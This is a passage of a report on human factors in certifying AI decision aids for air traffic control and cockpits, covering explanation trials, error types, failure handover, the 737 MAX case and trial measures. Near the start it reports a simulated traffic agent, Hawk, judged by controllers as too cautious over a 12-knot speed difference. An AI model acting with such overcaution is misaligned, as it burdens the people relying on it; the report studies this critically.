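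The newest work with controllers concerns AI agents that direct traffic themselves. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers commented aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, Hawk was allowing for the possibility that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

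This is a good example of an explanation that exposes a fault. The display gave the controllers a fact they could compare with their own judgement, although it showed nothing about how the model worked. The controllers had no traffic of their own to control and were free to study the agent, so it is unclear whether a busy controller would notice the same mistake.

### Where the four outcomes part

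| Project | Workload | Understanding | Acceptance | Correct acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | No significant effect of explanation | No clear benefit | Depended mainly on the advice itself | Not scored |
| ARTIMATION | Lower with the heat map, on a brain-activity index | No better with explanations | Two analyses disagree | Not scored |
| TAPAS | No scores in the paper | Sufficient with a short list | Often given despite a different preference | Malfunctions noticed, with no second display to compare |

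In ARTIMATION, workload changed in one direction while understanding stayed the same or fell. In MAHALO, acceptance varied widely at about the same level of understanding. Most MAHALO controllers already rated their understanding five or six out of six with the simplest display, which left little room for an explanation to help. These high ratings are unsurprising, since any experienced controller can work out why one of two conflicting aircraft should turn.

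Above all, an applicant needs to distinguish acceptance of a tool's advice from correct acceptance, which means accepting the advice when it is right. Projects have reason to measure acceptance, because a tool that nobody uses wastes money, but a persuasive explanation can raise acceptance of good and bad advice alike. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that MAHALO's controllers were open to the tool but less keen to accept its proposals without inspecting them first. A project team might record this as a problem with acceptance, but an assessor needs controllers to inspect proposals because the safety case depends on it.

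### Does more detail raise workload?

EASA assumes that explanations increase workload, but experiments have not confirmed this. In MAHALO, neither workload ratings nor response times changed significantly with the amount of explanation, and in ARTIMATION the brain-activity index fell. In interviews, however, experienced controllers in Toulouse and Madrid said they would not have time for more information.

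Both may be right, because the experiments gave people unusually long to respond. MAHALO presented one conflict per run and paused the simulation while controllers rated the advice. ARTIMATION's participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds and had no other tasks. A controller on duty who spends 30 seconds on a heat map may miss a radio call, and neither experiment could measure that risk.

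*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarizes earlier studies of decision aids in general and reports that, in most of them, more information about the aid's reasoning either shortened decision time or left it unchanged.

The claim is therefore unproven in aviation, and probably wrong as a general rule. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that controllers expect long explanations to be a burden in urgent situations. None of these projects tested this expectation under a full traffic load. An applicant can't cite MAHALO to argue that extra detail imposes no burden, because its longest version added only a diagram and a short text.

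### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

This claim matters most for certification, but it has the weakest support from the aviation projects. The controllers who diagnosed Hawk's mistake are one example, but no comparison group worked without the markings. MAHALO comes closest to a controlled test. Its fullest explanation seems to have helped some controllers notice a separation they disliked, though not necessarily an unsafe one.

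Experiments outside air traffic control are more encouraging. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing users the reasoning behind automated advice helped them use it more accurately, made their correct decisions faster and lowered their perceived workload. It also increased their trust, though designers can't assume that trust and accuracy will always rise together.

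The same experiment tested a display of the automation's confidence in each piece of advice. When confidence was low, people rejected more of both the bad and the good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Across all cases, the display brought no net benefit. A "low confidence" label on the conflict tool would probably also make controllers slower and more sceptical. That may be worthwhile if a bad instruction could bring two aircraft together and rejecting a good one only takes the controller some extra time. It would not be worthwhile for a tool that suggests radio frequencies.

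*Transparent Automated Advice* summarizes earlier studies in which transparency usually helped people choose between good and bad advice. Some experiments found no benefit, though, and at least one found that transparency made people agree with the automation more often, including when it was wrong. An applicant can use this research as a reason to expect an explanation to help, but not as a replacement for a test with the actual tool, because whether an error becomes visible depends on what the explanation contains.

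A medical study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), offers a useful model for such a test. It used 12 short cases that required urgent treatment decisions. Participants had no AI support in three cases. In another three the display summarised the information, and in the remaining six it also made recommendations on blood transfusion and brain surgery. Nine of the 12 recommendations were correct and three were deliberately wrong. An aviation version could show controllers the same conflicts with and without an explanation, and include some instructions that create a second conflict. Researchers could calculate the share of good advice that controllers accepted and the share of bad advice that they rejected.

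### Do experts need less detail than novices?

The main evidence comes from ARTIMATION, whose experts unanimously preferred the plain display and found it significantly more acceptable than either alternative. The students' acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. So experts do seem to *want* less detail, at least from a tool that is new to them.

It is unclear whether the experts need less explanation or only prefer less. In the 2025 analysis, the heat map lowered the workload index about equally in both groups. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts may have preferred the plain display out of habit, since it looked most like the tools they already knew. Age could also have played a part, as the experts were 41 years old on average and the students 22. The researchers did not score decisions, so the results don't show whether the experts lost anything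 by doing without the explanation.

By contrast, Cartocci and colleagues cite research in which more experienced users trusted AI less at first and asked for clearer explanations. In the ARTIMATION interviews, experts said they needed to know more about how the algorithm worked before they could trust it. They compared each proposal with their own solution, while students tended to treat the two as equal. An expert may therefore need to know why the tool's solution is better than theirs, while a novice may need help forming a solution.

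TAPAS users valued explanations during training but stopped consulting them once they understood the tool's approach. This suggests that familiarity with the tool also affects how much explanation people need, and it supports giving less detail to those who know the system, whatever their rank.

### Small samples and short trials

Controllers and pilots are hard to recruit because someone has to release them from duty, so samples in this field are usually small. This limits what can be concluded from a result of "no significant effect". In a simple comparison where everyone tries both displays, an experiment with *n* people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8/√n standard deviations. With MAHALO's 14 Swedish controllers, that is 0.75, a large difference. With 32 people it would be 0.49, but the team had to analyse the two countries separately because the advice and the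 interface differed. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect of explanations on workload in either country.

Using students is less of a problem in ARTIMATION than in many laboratory studies, because they had nearly finished their training and were deliberately included as a comparison group. By contrast, Westin and colleagues mention earlier work that trained personal models on 12 novices with no experience of air traffic control. Such participants can show whether a method works technically, but not what a professional would do with the advice. Even ARTIMATION's experts were instructors and former controllers, who may have been more patient with a new display than a controller on shift would be.

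In all the projects, users had only a short time with the tools. A session of two or three hours captures first impressions, when people are curious and perhaps suspicious. TAPAS gave its users three days, one of them for training in the planning exercise. None of the projects ran long enough for a controller to see hundreds of good proposals, which is when reliance is most likely to become excessive.

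Experiments are even harder when advice is almost always right, because participants see so few errors. Suppose a tool errs once in 200 proposals. A controller who sees 18 proposals, as in MAHALO, has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.995¹⁸). All 32 controllers together would see 576 proposals and about three errors, too few to compare displays. Researchers can add errors on purpose, as in the medical study, but people who receive bad advice one time in four soon learn to check everything. A more realistic trial would start with a long series of good proposals and place a few errors near the end, but it would take more of each participant's time, which researchers find hard to get.

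### What a designer can use now

Designers of conflict tools can already base a sensible default display on the list that controllers drew up in TAPAS. The display should show one solution, the aircraft involved, the time remaining and the predicted separation, and offer alternatives on request. The predicted separation is the most important item, because in MAHALO it was the feature of the advice that best explained why controllers accepted or changed it. Controllers can also check it against the radar picture.

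Controllers prefer different margins, so the tool could let each of them choose one within safe limits. Westin and colleagues propose this as a topic for further research. It would be much simpler than training a separate model for each controller, and it would remove a cause of disagreement that explanations can't resolve.

Heat maps, storyboards and decision trees are better suited to training, planning and the review of past decisions than to live displays. Participants in both ARTIMATION and TAPAS saw a use for them in those settings. A designer who still wants a heat map on the live display should test it with a full sector and working radio, and check whether people miss other events while they look at it.

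It is too early to shorten explanations automatically for experienced staff. A safer approach is to give everyone the same short explanation by default and record how often users open the details. If senior controllers rarely open them, the designer learns about their habits but still has to test whether they catch bad proposals without the details. The designer therefore needs to include some bad proposals in the trial and count separately the good ones that controllers reject and the bad ones they accept.

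## Designing for human error, over-reliance and system failure

An AI tool will sometimes be wrong, however good its explanations are, and the pilot or controller will sometimes agree with it. The crew-error guidance for conventional equipment in EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* similarly assumes that well-trained, rested crews make mistakes even in well-designed cockpits. Since an applicant can't guarantee an error rate, it has to identify the errors people could make and show how the design addresses each one.

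### The procedure

1. Predict the errors that each division of tasks and each part of the interface invites.
2. Remove those that a design change can remove.
3. Make sure users can detect the remaining errors and recover from them in the time available.
4. Plan for the AI's own failure, including who notices it, who takes over and with what equipment.

For the first three steps, cockpit applicants can use *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). A team with expertise in human factors, flying, system design and safety breaks the crew's work into tasks. For each task, the team asks whether a pilot could omit it, do it too early or too late, use the wrong control or misread the information. It then rates how severe the result would be in each phase of flight, first without protections and then with them. In normal conditions,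 the design passes if the effect is no worse than "major", a category that includes a significant increase in crew workload.

GAMA lets some protections lower the severity rating, such as an interlock that blocks a wrong input or an alert that lets the crew correct it. Confirmation steps and switch guards don't lower the rating, because they make an error less likely but leave its effects unchanged. For example, adding an "Are you sure?" prompt after a pilot accepts a bad route would not improve the rating. An applicant may use such steps and guards only after exhausting other practicable protections, to argue that the error is no longer "reasonably expected in service".

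The method needs some adjustment for AI. Accepting bad advice combines a human error with a wrong output, and a model can produce a wrong output without any repairable fault. GAMA recommends limiting severity to "major" if the applicant treats the wrong output as part of normal operation, but sets no fixed limit if the applicant treats it as a failure, because the failure already has its own severity. Treating it as normal operation is stricter and makes more sense for a tool whose maker expects it to be wrong once in 200 proposals. The task analysis should also include the AI's tasks, or the team will miss cases in which a pilot leaves a job undone because the AI seems to be doing it.

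### How AI changes human error

EASA expects AI to affect five familiar types of error. The examples again use the diversion assistant.

| Type of error | Expected effect of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, or doing the wrong thing | Users act on output that is plausible but wrong | The captain accepts an airport that has just closed |
| Omission, or leaving a task out | Users believe the AI is doing a task that is theirs | Neither pilot watches the weather after choosing an airport |
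| Slip, or an unintended action | More approvals give more chances to press the wrong button | The first officer taps "Accept" instead of "Compare" |
| Lapse, or forgetting | Users stop looking up information because the AI "has it covered" | Nobody opens the latest airport report |
| Mistake, or a wrong judgement | Users misread the AI's solution or ignore other information | The captain takes "best option" to mean that the airport is open |

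EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely with each step from Level 1B to 2B. The experiments with controllers were too short to test this, but it is plausible because users have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right.

These types of error need different remedies. Showing a fact the captain can check beside the recommendation may stop the captain from accepting a bad airport. It won't help with the omission, because the pilots need to see that the assistant stopped monitoring the weather once they made their choice. For the slip, the designer can move the two buttons apart and add an undo function. A reminder at the right moment helps against the lapse. The wording "best of the airports checked at 13:05" is harder to misjudge than "best option".

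### Do approval prompts need a wider rule?

The error-management paragraph, CS 25.1302(d), excludes skill-related errors "associated with manual control of the aeroplane". In Issue 02, EASA takes this to exclude slips in operating an aircraft. It also expects slips to matter more with AI, because pilots will have to acknowledge and approve more outputs. If EASA is right on both points, the requirement doesn't cover slips even though AI will make them more important.

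CS 25.1302(d) excludes errors in hand-flying, such as raising the nose too late on landing, but it covers errors such as pressing the wrong button. EASA's guidance gives the examples of turning the wrong knob and accidentally shutting down a hydraulic pump, and GAMA adds tapping a touchscreen twice. Accidentally approving an AI's action is the same kind of error, so cockpit applicants don't need a wider rule to cover it. They do need an accepted way to show that the number, timing and content of approval prompts are reasonable. EASA could also state in a special condition that approving an AI's action never counts as manual control. Air traffic control has no equivalent of CS 25.1302, so it lacks a rule covering these errors.

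Slips are probably the smaller problem. Suppose an assistant submits 30 proposals for approval per flight and one in 200 is wrong. That is an average of 0.15 wrong proposals per flight.

- If pilots press the wrong button once in 1,000 approvals, a slip lets a wrong proposal through about once in 6,700 flights.
- If pilots have stopped reading one prompt in five, habit lets a wrong proposal through about once in 33 flights.

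A second confirmation would prevent some of the slips but make the habit worse. EASA warns against adding too many protections because crews find ways around those that become a nuisance.

It would be better to require the pilot's approval only for steps that are hard to undo, and the pilot should see what those steps will change before approving them. Many aircraft already show a modified route as a temporary flight plan, which the crew reviews before activating it. However, where designers remove an approval, the pilot can only object to the system's action and no longer has to consent to it first.

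### Human-AI resource management

EASA proposes human-AI resource management (HAIRM), a counterpart to pilots' crew resource management for teams that include an AI. So far the method is barely developed. Issue 02 lists errors to anticipate, such as unclear authority or a breakdown in teamwork, but for several of the remedies it refers applicants to other objectives. One reference, meant to point to guidance on team roles, instead points to the objective on switching between speech and displays, presumably because the numbering changed.

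Five objectives cover errors by the user:

- HF-26 calls for a design that makes errors less likely. For example, users shouldn't have to read a value on one page, remember it and type it in on another.
- HF-27 covers HAIRM errors. They include confusion over the allocation pattern and misunderstandings in speech.
- HF-28 requires tolerance of errors. The system checks that an entry has the expected format, asks for a new one if necessary, and logs errors so that the maker can find patterns.
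- HF-29 requires opportunities to detect an error, such as a display or spoken repetition of an entry before the system acts on it. The system can also react to something missing, like a frequency change that pilots normally make on entering busy airspace near an airport.
- HF-30 requires an efficient way to inform the user of an error once the system has detected it.

Error tolerance and error detection can conflict. If an assistant silently corrects a mistyped airport code, the flight continues smoothly, but the pilot doesn't learn about the error and can't object if the correction is wrong. Under HF-30, informing the user takes priority.

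The most demanding part of HF-27 concerns cross-checks. When an AI replaces one of two people who check each other, EASA wants the applicant to review the procedures so that they remain at least as effective. An AI can easily verify that an altitude is within the allowed range, but not that it is the altitude the pilot meant to enter. According to EASA's older cockpit guidance, equipment often can't determine the crew's intent. A human colleague who heard the controller's instruction often can, so the AI is an equivalent replacement only if it also has access to the instruction and interprets it correctly.

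### Warning the user when the AI fails

HF-31 to HF-34 cover system failures. The system should diagnose the failure and describe its effects (HF-31), propose a solution such as a backup or a manual process (HF-32), help carry out the solution after the user confirms it (HF-33), and inform the user that it keeps logs for later analysis (HF-34). Under the guidance on HF-32, users should also know when to expect normal service again, which suits a control room with technicians nearby better than a cockpit.

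EASA's objectives on system failure, HF-31 to HF-34, would make little sense if the failed model had to diagnose itself. EASA's guidance on HF-06 distinguishes an AI that isn't functioning, one that functions but gives inappropriate output, and one that could function but relies on unreliable information. The first is usually obvious, but the second is the hardest to detect because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. HF-31 to HF-34 refer to "the system", whereas the objectives on user error refer to "the AI-based system". This seems to leave room for a separate, conventional monitor to do the diagnosis, and applicants should use one.

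Two explainability objectives cover warnings before an outright failure. EXP-19, on unsafe operating conditions, closely follows an existing rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309(c), so cockpit applicants can build on their experience with other warnings. The procedures that EXP-18 requires cover not only the AI's confidence but also whether it is still within its operational design domain. A general instruction to be careful would not be a procedure. The conflict tool for air traffic controllers might have these:

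| Monitoring result | What it means | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the design domain | Nobody has shown that the model works here | Ignores its proposals and uses the conventional tools |
| Low confidence within the domain | The inputs are valid but the answer is doubtful | Works out a solution independently, then compares |
| Input missing or too old | The model may work, but with a wrong picture | Gets the current data before deciding |

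Monitoring a model's confidence can't replace checking its inputs, because a model that receives an ordinary flight plan that is an hour out of date may give a wrong output with high confidence.

### Handing control back to a person

When an AI fails, a pilot or controller has to notice, understand the situation and act, often after a long period of doing little. Noticing is harder when a model's answers gradually get worse than when an autopilot disconnects, because only the autopilot sounds an alarm. Understanding the situation may take longest, because the pilot or controller hasn't followed how it developed. Acting may require skills they last used months ago.

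Alerting pilots that the autopilot has disconnected is only the first part of a handover. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots noticed the alarm immediately, but one of them raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

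An automated cockpit system should start explaining its behaviour to the crew before any sudden disconnection. EASA already expects such a system to inform the crew when it nears the limits of its authority, and to show what it is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. A pilot who has seen this information throughout the flight has less to work out when the system stops.

The order in which the screen lists aircraft during a handover matters too. Suppose a controller takes over 12 aircraft from an AI and needs 10 seconds to become familiar with each, or two minutes in total. If two of the aircraft will come too close in 90 seconds, an alphabetical list could put them last, and the controller would reach them too late. The screen should show that pair first, and a separate program has to keep the list ready in case the AI can't produce it. If noticing the problem, understanding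 it and acting on it take longer than the time available, the system has to warn the controller earlier or keep the aircraft safe by itself for longer, because a better alarm won't be enough.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX changed

Safety assessments often assume that the crew will limit the effects of a failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, that assumption was wrong. The aircraft's MCAS software, which was conventional and not AI, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

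Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with their controls and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure from memory to cut off the electric trim. It therefore rated the hazard as "major". Its simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it or the other alerts the failure would trigger.

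On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly. The pilots also had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The Lion Air crew kept countering the nose-down trim without cutting off the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew did cut it off, but couldn't adjust the trim by hand and switched the electric trim back on. The two accidents killed 346 people. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. The assumed response was therefore possible, but a safety assessment needs to be based on a response that pilots make reliably.

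The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both investigations, made recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers to consider how the combined alerts from a failure affect the way pilots recognize and respond to it. It also called for better methods of validating assumptions about pilots, and for standards for diagnostic tools that help crews see which problem matters most.

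Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. In November 2020, the FAA cleared a redesign in which MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and always leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. The FAA also required simulator training. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had found most applicants did nothing systematic to show that their assumptions about crew behaviour were valid, and had proposed a memorandum setting out a documented process with traceable evidence. According to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, the memorandum covers the mental steps a crew takes to recognise a failure and work out what is happening. Another EASA proposal, CM-21.A-A-003, concerns reported in-service occurrences to which human actions contributed.

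"The pilot will notice a bad recommendation" is an assumption. An applicant should write down each such assumption in enough detail for others to challenge it, including which cue the pilot will notice, within how many seconds, and which other alerts will compete for attention. If the cue is a small grey time stamp and the pilot is dealing with an engine failure, reviewers can easily see before any trial that the pilot could miss it.

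### Backups, off switches and practice

EASA provides for extra protection, called safety risk mitigation, if the evidence on learning assurance and explainability leaves too much risk. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether this protection is necessary, and under SRM-02, the applicant adds it. One option is a monitor that disables the AI when its output looks wrong and hands over to a traditional backup. Another is a switch that lets users turn the AI off so that wrong outputs don't distract them. EASA intends this protection solely for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, so an off switch can't compensate for a confusing interface.

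A backup works only if it doesn't fail together with the AI. A conventional program that reads the same faulty data feed as the model will confirm the model's error. The backup also has to be good enough for the conditions in which people will need it. If a control room accepts 20% more traffic because of an AI tool, controllers can't simply return to the old tools when that tool fails at the busiest hour. The provider needs a plan to reduce the traffic, and the controllers need enough time to carry it out.

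An off switch is simple and lets the user overrule the system, but it helps only if the user notices the fault. Turning the system off can also remove functions the user still needs, so the guidance on HF-06 calls for a warning about them. Separate switches for advice and for actions would let a pilot stop an assistant from changing the route while keeping its list of airports.

Both solutions rely on people who can still do the work. In 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they had little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is a concern for tools like the diversion assistant, which take over this kind of thinking.

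Evidence on AI itself comes from medicine, where a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skill could decline within months of introducing AI. The study covered Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and nobody has shown the same effect in pilots or controllers.

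Regular practice without the AI is the obvious remedy. On quiet days, pilots could compare airports themselves before looking at the assistant's ranking, which would also show them where it tends to be wrong. This takes time and gives up some of the tool's benefit, and it doesn't prepare anyone for a failure under pressure. Airlines and control centres also need simulator sessions in which the AI fails without notice, sometimes silently. The applicant should list every skill its fallback relies on and state how often users must practise it. If an airline can't realistically provide that practice, the safety case shouldn't depend on the skill.

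### A recommendation based on old weather

Suppose the advising version of the diversion assistant (Level 1B) recommends Lyon. The aircraft is 25 minutes from Lyon and 30 from Geneva, the two airports are 20 minutes apart, and the crew has 40 minutes of fuel above the final reserve. The assistant's data link failed an hour ago. Its last weather report from Lyon, timed at 13:05, shows clear skies, but fog has since closed the airport.

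The likely errors are that the captain accepts Lyon and that neither pilot checks the weather again. Two protections from earlier in the design don't help. Lyon passes the conventional calculation of fuel and runway length because neither has changed, and the model's confidence is high because clear skies are an easy case. The applicant would find this gap by checking which data each protection uses.

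Designers can remove much of the problem by having the system check the age of every report. Airports normally issue weather reports every 30 or 60 minutes, so if the latest one is 70 minutes old, at least one is missing. EASA recommends removing misleading information from displays, and gives the example of steering guidance that disappears when its data are wrong. The assistant should likewise remove its ranking. It should still list the airports, because the failed link affects all of them and the pilots still need distances and runway lengths. Each airport could be marked "weather unknown since 13:05", in a style that pilots would not mistake for good weather.

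If the crew turns towards Lyon anyway, the error remains recoverable for a limited time. With straight routes, constant speed and no wind, the figures are:

| Crew turns towards Geneva | Time already flown | Time left to Geneva | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| At the last possible moment | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| On reaching Lyon | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | 45 minutes, 5 of them from the reserve |

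If the pilots need three minutes to notice the problem, agree on a new plan and start the turn, the warning has to reach them within 17 minutes. The next half-hourly report could come too late even if the link recovered. The procedure should therefore have the first officer ask for Lyon's current weather by radio, which doesn't depend on the failed link, before the aircraft turns.

The assistant still works but relies on unreliable information. To meet HF-31, it could show "Data link lost, no new weather", and for HF-32 it could suggest getting reports for Lyon and Geneva by radio. The first officer could then enter the reports by hand, and the assistant would calculate a new ranking, as intended in HF-33. If that takes too long, the pilots can compare the two airports themselves, provided they have practised it.

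In a worksheet like GAMA's, the unprotected error would probably rate as "hazardous" or worse, since the crew could arrive at a closed airport and have to use reserve fuel to divert. With the age check and the radio call, the crew would lose a few minutes and have more work, which would rate as "major" at most.

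## Showing that the design works: trials, measures and evidence

The old-weather case was rated "major" at most, but that rating depends on behaviour nobody has tested. The captain has to notice that the ranking has disappeared and the first officer has to ask for Lyon's weather by radio, both before the last safe moment to turn. An applicant has to back such claims with evidence that an authority can check.

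### From plan to approval

1. Agree with the authority on what the evidence must show.
2. Decide how closely to examine each part of the design.
3. Test early prototypes with a few users.
4. Run simulator trials with representative users.
5. Resolve every finding and retest the changes.
6. Monitor the tool in service.

EASA recommends starting with non-binding technical exchanges, in which the applicant describes the tool's function, limits and data, the human's role and the planned monitoring before anyone discusses the approval route. Lanzi and colleagues point out that companies can also sign a pre-application or innovation partnership contract with EASA. These talks should produce a list of claims, each with a measure and a pass mark set before the trial, because an applicant who sets pass marks afterwards can pick ones the design has already met.

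In the second step, the AMC to CS 25.1302 applies more scrutiny to features that are more novel, complex or integrated. The diversion assistant's list of airports is an ordinary display, so a review of the drawings may be enough. The learned ranking is new, and pilots combine it with fuel and weather information from other instruments, so it should be tested in a simulator.

Early prototypes can be simple. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person plays the part of the AI, so designers can try out a dialogue before anyone has trained a model. Five pilots are enough to find common problems. If a label confuses one pilot in three, the chance that it confuses at least one of the five is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. For a problem that affects one pilot in 50, the chance is about 10%.

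Representative users are the people who will use the tool in service, including recently qualified first officers and pilots from airlines with different procedures. A company's own test pilots are not representative because they know too much about the tool. When a trial reveals a problem, the applicant has to find the cause, change the design and test it again with new crews, because the first crews now know where the problem occurs.

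### The SESAR process for air traffic tools

Air traffic providers have no equivalent of CS 25.1302 for organising their evidence, but they can use SESAR's Human Performance Assessment Process. It covers roles and responsibilities, the interface, teams and communication, and the transition to operations. Assessors work out what the new tool changes, identify the human-performance arguments it affects, test those arguments while improving the design, and judge whether the project is ready for its next stage.

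Each argument starts with a general claim and narrows it to something measurable. For the conflict tool, "the display supports the controller's task" might become "controllers find the predicted separation within three seconds", which a simulator trial can test. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the result is a human-factors "case" that shows where a design complies with the principles, where it doesn't and where it doesn't need to. A later EU project, SAFEMODE, added a platform with more than 20 tools and techniques for producing the evidence.

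The process is a good way to make sure that a project team has asked the right questions, but it doesn't set the pass marks. An applicant with an AI tool also has to add arguments, such as "controllers reject unsafe proposals".

### HUCAN's assessment cycle

HUCAN, which compared EASA's and SESAR's processes, also developed a method for assessing a design repeatedly as it matures. Lanzi and colleagues rate maturity on two scales, one for the technology and one for its readiness for human users. The two ratings can differ widely, for example when a model has run on live traffic data for a year but only the engineers who built it have used the interface.

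Each pass through the cycle has seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria.
2. Describe the people, equipment and procedures.
3. List the conditions that can vary, from ordinary delays to rare failures.
4. Build critical scenarios from them.
5. Assess each scenario.
6. Combine the results and decide whether the design is acceptable.
7. If the results are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and repeat step 5.

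Steps 3 and 4 are the most useful for human factors because they can reveal accidents in which nothing fails. For example, a controller might read a little slowly, a pilot might ask for an instruction again, and the flight plan might be two minutes old. These delays are ordinary, but together they could use up the time the conflict tool allows.

The assessment covers ten areas of performance, including safety, human factors, liability and efficiency, so a team can see when an improvement in one harms another. A toolbox lists 15 methods and when each is suitable. Task analysis and usability tests come at the early and middle stages, and simulations with users start around the middle. The toolbox has no methods for learning assurance, for which Lanzi and colleagues refer to other work.

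HUCAN's expert group judged the approach only on paper and considered it sound and practical, though developers also wanted the toolbox to fit industrial validation better. Lanzi and colleagues say the approach still has to go through several use cases, so nobody knows yet whether it makes certification faster or finds more problems.

### Kirwan's 165 requirements

SESAR's process and HUCAN's cycle organise the work, whereas Kirwan supplies detailed questions for a design team to answer. The list builds on earlier human-factors research, SESAR's process, EASA's guidance and the AI Act:

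| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 |
| Sense-making, including explanation and shared awareness | 44 |
| Communication | 21 |
| Teamworking | 11 |
| Errors and failure management | 13 |
| Competencies and training | 18 |
| Organisational readiness | 25 |

These counts add up to 167, two more than the stated total of 165. EASA's guidance also includes 51 of the requirements. Much of the rest concerns matters outside EASA's focus, such as staffing, job satisfaction and whether users will accept the tool.

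Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan went through the list with the teams behind HAIKU's three prototypes, typically for a full day each. The review of the cockpit aid for startled pilots raised 27 issues for redesign or further tests. For example, the team reconsidered whether the aid could interfere with other alerts in an emergency and how pilots would know whether it was on. It also took up workload measures for its next simulations. The most useful discussions were about roles and sense-making for the diversion assistant, and about teaming and errors for the tower assistant.

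Many requirements did not apply to the startle aid, and the team could not yet answer most questions about training and organisation. That is normal for a prototype, but an applicant has to return to those questions before the tool enters service.

The 27 issues are good evidence that a structured review finds things a design team has overlooked. However, Kirwan both wrote the list and reported the reviews. An older method, such as a day's review using the AMC to CS 25.1302, might have found most of the same issues or only a few, but no second team tried one on the same prototype. The list is best used to prepare for a trial, because a design team can wrongly agree that an alert is clear.

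### Measuring workload

People can report their workload, or researchers can infer it from performance or physiological measurements. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). The Bedford scale came from British flight testing, and Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) came from air traffic control.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
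| NASA-TLX | Six ratings after a task: mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and own performance | Memory fades, and an average can hide a problem | After a block of cases |
| Bedford scale | Spare capacity from 1 (plenty) to 10 (task abandoned) | Pilots may not like to admit that they had none | After each short case |
| ISA | A rating from 1 to 5 every few minutes during the task | The prompt interrupts, and overloaded people skip it | In long air traffic simulations |
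| Secondary task | Performance on an extra task | The extra task can disturb the main one | To check spare capacity without asking |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity | Light, speech, movement and emotion affect them too | To locate a peak in time, alongside another measure |

A NASA-TLX average can hide high ratings on individual scales that a certification team needs to know about. Suppose one display scores 80 out of 100 for mental demand, 80 for time demand, 60 for effort, 40 for performance, 30 for frustration and 10 for physical demand, where higher is always worse. Another scores 50 on everything. Both average 50, but only the first leaves pilots short of time. The applicant should therefore report the six ratings separately.

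Missing ISA answers need similar care. If a controller gives four ratings of 3 and misses two prompts at the busiest moment, the recorded average is 3. If the controller had answered both prompts with a 5, the average would have been 3.7.

For the diversion assistant, the Bedford scale suits the individual cases because pilots use it to rate their spare capacity directly. Radio calls make a good secondary task, since pilots have to answer them anyway. Brain activity is harder to use because, as in ARTIMATION, a lower reading may mean either that the display helped or that people thought less. The same ambiguity affects every workload measure, because a crew that accepts all advice without reading it will also report a low workload.

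### Measuring awareness and correct acceptance

Researchers often test situation awareness by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking questions, a method called SAGAT. In a trial of the assistant, they could ask pilots how old Lyon's weather report is and who is monitoring the weather now. The answers are either right or wrong, which is a great advantage, but the freeze interrupts the task, and pilots may start memorising details they expect to be asked about. In a less disruptive version, SPAM, researchers ask the questions by radio while the flight continues and also time the answers. However, a pilot who understands the situation well may still answer late because of workload.

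Self-ratings such as SART are easy to collect but weak for this purpose. SART calculates awareness as understanding − (demand − supply), where demand is the attention the situation requires and supply is the attention a person has available. Because people rate their own understanding, a captain who is confident but wrong about the weather at Lyon would score well.

Correct acceptance can be measured with d′ from signal detection theory, which shows how well crews tell good advice from bad. It is calculated from the shares of good and bad advice that they accept: d′ = z(good accepted) − z(bad accepted), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

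Suppose crews using a plain display accept 95% of good advice and 10% of bad advice, so d′ = 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.9. With a more persuasive display, they accept 99% and 50%, so d′ = 2.33 − 0 = 2.3. They accept more of the good advice but are worse at telling good advice from bad.

### A trial for the diversion assistant

The trial below is for the advising version (Level 1B), and all its figures are illustrative. Thirty crews of two airline pilots take part. Each crew first handles four diversions with today's equipment, as a baseline, and then trains on the assistant with 12 good recommendations. After that, it uses three versions of the display:

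- Short: three airports in order, with the time of each weather report.
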